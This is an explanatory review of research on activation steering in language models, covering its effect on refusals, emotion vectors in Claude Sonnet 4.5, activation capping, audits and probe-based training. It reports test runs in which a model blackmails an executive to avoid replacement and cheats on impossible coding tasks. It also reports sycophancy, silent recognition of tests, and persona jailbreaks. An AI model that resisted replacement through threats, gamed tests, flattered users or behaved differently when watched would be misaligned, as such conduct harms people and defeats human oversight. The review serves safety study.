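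Xiong and colleagues also report that steering moves harmful requests into the region of activation space where harmless ones usually lie. In a two-dimensional picture of Llama-3-8B's activations, 61% of harmful requests crossed the boundary under compliance steering and 58% under JSON steering. But the compliance vector cut the model's refusal rate by 56 percentage points, as measured by their second classifier, and the JSON vector cut it by only three. Crossing the boundary in this picture is therefore weak evidence of whether the model will refuse. The researchers acknowledge that the picture is only illustrative.

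### Attempts to preserve refusal

Removing the refusal direction from a vector takes little compute, but Li and colleagues found that most of the effect on refusal remains. One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods similarly finds a direction for false refusals, reduces its overlap with the direction for genuine ones, and removes the result from the activations. This method reduced safety under jailbreaks less than a difference in means did on all four models, but on Llama-3.1-8B safety still fell by 25 points, compared with 28.

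Another approach is to include refusals of harmful requests among the examples used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B with 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts. The results look excellent at first:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No steering | Compliance vector | Vector with refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers plain harmful requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
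| Answers under an automated jailbreak | 73% | 93% | 76% |

However, the new vector prevented only one refusal in 100 harmless requests, so it may be safe mainly because it has little effect. Goyal and Daumé applied the same idea to the other four methods in the first table, and safety still fell under jailbreaks. With a difference in means on Llama-3.1-8B, safety fell by 28 points whether or not the examples included refusals. They also doubt that tuning vectors on known jailbreaks would protect a model against new ones.

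*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It assumes that the part of a vector that harms safety contributes little to the intended behaviour, and that finding this part requires more than one known refusal direction. The method searches for the harmful part while preserving the vector's intended effect and limiting refusals of harmless requests. Without that limit, a defence could succeed by making the model refuse everything. Mathematically, many different vectors can have the same effect on a target, which suggests that a vector can be made safer without losing its intended effect.

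Steered models need testing whatever defence is used. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch, and testing the steered model with attacks before release and again whenever the vector, its strength or its location changes.

### A controller with many vectors

All four studies steered one property at a time. A controller with separate settings for traits such as warmth, formality and brevity would apply several vectors at once, and their effects on refusal would add up. Suppose each of five vectors has a cosine of −0.1 with the refusal readout and a strength of 8. Each lowers the readout by 0.8, which may be too little to notice in a test, but together they lower it by 4. If the signs were random, the typical total change would be about 1.8 ($0.8\sqrt{5}$), but people tend to want assistants that are open, agreeable and willing to help, and Li and colleagues'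 results for openness and sycophancy suggest that such traits often shift refusal in the same direction.

An operator could try to offset the loss with a vector that strengthens refusal. But different vectors affect different requests, so the two might cancel on average while the model still complies with some harmful requests and starts refusing some harmless ones.

Testing every combination isn't practical. Ten traits that can each be raised, lowered or left alone have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ settings, before counting different strengths. Testing each setting on 100 harmful requests would mean generating almost six million answers. Even if the model refused all 100 requests under one setting, it could still fail to refuse up to 3% of similar requests under that setting, at 95% confidence. The controller would need a safeguard that works for any combination, such as a separate, unsteered model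 that checks the answers.

Conditional steering, which worked well in Siu and colleagues' tests on refusal, could help by switching off every vector when a request looks harmful. But it has to detect harmful requests from the model's activations, and jailbreaks make those activations resemble the ones that harmless requests produce. It may therefore leave the vectors on for the requests where they do the most damage.

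## Steering in the models companies release

Almost every experiment described so far used an open model. The evidence on closed commercial models comes from case studies by the companies that make them. In the most detailed one, Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models at the time.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent emotions. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

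They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, on 100 topics. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensations. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens, starting from the 50th. The vector for emotion $e$ is

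$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

where $\bar h_e$ is the average over the stories for that emotion. This compares each emotion with the average of them all, so it doesn't need an opposite for words such as "nostalgic". Finally, they removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, since those probably have little to do with emotion.

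The vectors respond to more than wording. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a test in which a user says they took Tylenol and only the dose changes. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the reading along the "afraid" vector rose and that along the "calm" vector fell.

The vectors also changed the model's stated preferences among activities. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. On average, "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points and "hostile" lowered it by 303. Against an activity that started with the same rating, a 212-point gain would raise the chance of being chosen from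 50% to 77%, and a 303-point loss would cut it to 15%. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector's reading had predicted the model's preferences beforehand. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that linear probes on Gemma detected concepts well but steered badly.

### Blackmail and cheating in tests

In the best-known part of the study, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. This is the rate in one scenario according to the paper, but across a suite of similar scenarios according to Anthropic's summary.

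The researchers also gave the model coding tasks that no honest solution can complete. One asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python's built-in function can. The numbers in the test lists happen to rise in regular steps, so a model can pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula, although the function would then give wrong totals for other lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive and how often it cheated on this task:

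| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate", strength 0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate", strength −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm", strength 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm", strength −0.05 | 66% | 100% |

The strengths are fractions of the typical length of the residual stream vector. A push of 0.05 at right angles to the activations would turn them by only about three degrees, so fairly weak steering had large effects. The effects also held across seven impossible coding tasks, where raising the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, while the same change for "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

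The steered model might still blackmail someone occasionally, despite the zeros in the table. Going from 22% to 72% raises the log-odds of blackmail by about 2.2, and lowering them by the same amount from 22% would give a rate of about 3%. At that rate, a few dozen runs could easily include no blackmail.

The blackmail results come from an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released. Sofroniew and colleagues chose it because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. The results show that steering can change this kind of decision in a large commercial model, but they are weak evidence of how often the released model would blackmail someone.

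None of the experiments on combined steering had the model use tools, but the coding tasks did. The model ran its code, read the failed tests and tried again, and steering affected what it did several steps later. The reasoning it wrote didn't always show this. When the researchers steered away from "calm", it wrote outbursts in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. But when they steered towards "desperate", it could cheat in calm, methodical prose, and someone who checked only the tone of the text would have missed the steering.

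### Anger and the trouble with a dial

Steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, but the rate fell at higher strengths. At a strength of 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. Strong steering away from "calm" had the same effect.

An invented example shows how this can produce a curve that rises and then falls. Suppose anger makes the model more likely to act against the executive, but also makes it less likely to do so by blackmail:

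| | No steering | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts against the executive | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those acts that are blackmail | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Blackmail rate | 20% | 54% | 18% |

An operator who measured only blackmail would think the strong setting slightly safer than no steering, although the model does harm in 90% of runs at that setting. In the inverted U that Bas and Novak found, the target behaviour declined as the text became incoherent, so an operator could have detected the problem with a coherence score. That score might miss the harm here, because an angry email to the whole company can be coherent. Steering may therefore change an emotion smoothly and still switch the model from one action to another, so the operator would have to check what the model does at each setting.

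The vectors' names also don't reliably predict their effects. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model then expressed few moral reservations, which suggests something like hesitation had been restraining it.

Steering towards "calm", which looks like the safest vector in these tests, made the model more sycophantic in conversations where users made implausible claims. Steering towards "happy" or "loving" did the same, and steering away from these emotions made the model harsher. One user claimed to paint disasters before they happened. The unsteered model politely explained coincidence and selective memory, but with "loving" at 0.1 it called the paintings "a profound gift". An operator who turned up "calm" to prevent cheating might therefore get more flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that developers should aim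 for a balance of emotions, or find a way to separate warmth from sycophancy. They haven't shown that a second vector could separate the two, which joint control would require.

### Capping the Assistant Axis

An operator can steer a model only when it strays too far from its normal behaviour, instead of pushing it towards a trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried this on open models in *The Assistant Axis*, a project involving several Anthropic researchers.

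Researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as a lawyer, a jester and a ghost. For each character, they collected 1,200 answers and averaged the model's activations. The direction along which these averages varied most ran from fantastical characters to roles such as consultant and reviewer, and the model's ordinary assistant persona was close to the consultant and reviewer end. They defined the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activations for all the characters the model fully played from the average for its ordinary assistant persona.

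Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The models also moved along the axis without steering. Coding and practical questions kept them near the assistant end, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own consciousness moved them away. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

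To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the reading along the axis, a method they call activation capping. With $v$ for the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ for the minimum,

$$h' = h - \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)\,v$$

If $\tau$ is 5, a reading of 3 becomes 5 and a reading of 7 stays at 7. This is conditional steering in which the reading along a single direction determines when to steer and how strongly. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of readings in the data they had used to build the character vectors, and applied it at every token in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

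Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that give the model a new persona. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence held steady. These tests cover more than the exam scores that misled researchers elsewhere, and the emotional intelligence test is useful because capping could plausibly have made the models cold. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by comparing settings on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

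They also replayed the worrying conversations with capping on. Llama now recognised signs of serious distress, and Qwen stopped encouraging a user's delusions about having awakened it. These are some of the few results on steering over many turns. But the replays kept the user's messages the same, whereas a real user would have responded to the new replies.

This method suits persona jailbreaks because they move the activations away from the assistant end, which is what the cap detects. A jailbreak that leaves the model sounding like a helpful assistant might never trigger the cap. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums set on English did not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. A company would therefore need to check the cap in each language its users speak before relying on it, and may need to set a separate minimum for each.

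### Steering and reading in audits

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous or dishonest behaviour and describe much of the testing in a report called a system card. Steering helps them check whether a pattern in the model's activations contributes to a behaviour. For example, a probe for "desperate" may read high whenever a model cheats, but failing tests might cause both the high reading and the cheating. If changing the activations along the "desperate" direction also changes the rate of cheating, the direction plays some part in it. An auditor can learn this even from a vector with far too many side effects to use in a product.

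Auditors also read activations without changing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding rather than directly for true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

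The tool showed that test scenarios can mislead, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail anyone in a scenario much like the one above and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs of test recognition in more than 5% of cases. In most of the 16, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it.

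An emotion vector could also, in principle, lower the blackmail rate by making the scenario look more like a test, which would not help outside tests. The Decoder describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing mentions of a test from a model's written reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common. Steering lets an auditor try removing the model's recognition of a test when it appears only in the activations.

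### Using internal signals in training

Developers have an option that most users of steering lack, which is to change the weights. The researchers behind *Persona Vectors* proposed steering a model during training, and others use the activations to decide what training should reward. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, bring several such methods together. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying models' internals. Training minimises

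$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathcal R(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal R$ is the ordinary training loss, $\omega$ measures an unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty can apply to what the model expresses. A probe reads the model's activations as it works through a problem, and training penalises attempts in which they suggest cheating. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models were given maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open the file almost every time, and adding the penalty reduced this to nearly zero. When the models were then given chess problems, the one trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the one trained with it. Few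 steering experiments show such clear transfer to a new task.

Training can also penalise a model for relying on a particular direction. Let $s$ be the model's score for a job applicant and $v$ the direction for gender in its activations. The simplest penalty is the average of $(\nabla s \cdot v)^2$, the squared rate at which the score changes along $v$. If the activations are $(z_1, z_2)$, the score is $2z_1 + 3z_2$ and $v$ is $(0, 1)$, the penalty is $3^2 = 9$. Training can reduce it to zero by changing the score so that it no longer depends on $z_2$, without removing gender from the activations. Fel and colleagues used penalties of this kind to make models of 7 to 32 billion parameters less sycophantic, and report that the models kept their general abilities.

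Training may defeat the probe without removing the behaviour. In an image model that had learned to identify birds by their backgrounds, penalising one fixed direction led the network to encode the background along another. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps tracked this shift, and accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from about 85% to 95%. In the language models, the original probe worked much less well after training that could alter its reading directly, but a newly fitted probe could usually find the concept again. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model also helped, because training can change the copy's activations only by changing the text.

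An earlier Goodfire project used probes to reward accuracy during training and reduced hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B by 58%, at about a ninetieth of the cost of using a language model as judge. Part of that reduction came from running the probes while the model answered, rather than from training.

Training has an advantage for behaviours that no user should get, such as cheating, because nobody has to choose a steering strength for each situation. It is less suitable for warmth or formality, because users want different amounts of them. It also needs a reliable probe for every behaviour it targets. Naomi Saphra, a language model researcher at Boston University, told Booth that the practical value depends partly on whether the improvement justifies the work of finding and interpreting these signals.

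### The models tested and the models in use

Booth reports that Goodfire has tested its technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. If that refers to its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, a frontier system would have around ten trillion. Companies rarely publish the real numbers. Most steering research has the same limitation, as a selection of the models in it shows:

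| Model | Parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 and 13 billion | July 2023 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Mid-2024 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | July 2024 |
| Qwen2.5 | up to 32 billion | September 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | December 2024 |
| Qwen 3 | up to 32 billion | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not published | September 2025 |

Even the emotion study appeared six months after Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 by then. Lu and colleagues note differences besides size and age: their three models use all their weights for every token and had no training in extended reasoning, whereas many commercial models use only some of their weights for each token, were trained in extended reasoning, or both.

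It isn't clear which way the gap biases the evidence. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make steering easier, but in the tests of the 512 concepts, steering didn't improve steadily with model size. Simply averaging activations did produce strong steering vectors in Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. Comparing its steered and unsteered rates doesn't show whether telling the model to stay calm would have worked as well, and on open models a plain instruction has often worked better than steering.

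None of this work describes a company steering a general assistant for ordinary users. People can steer open models through public services, like the one Korznikov and colleagues tested. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user, but these probes read activations without changing them. Lu and colleagues list making activation capping practical in real products as an open challenge. A company could steer its product without announcing it, so we can't tell from the published research whether any do.
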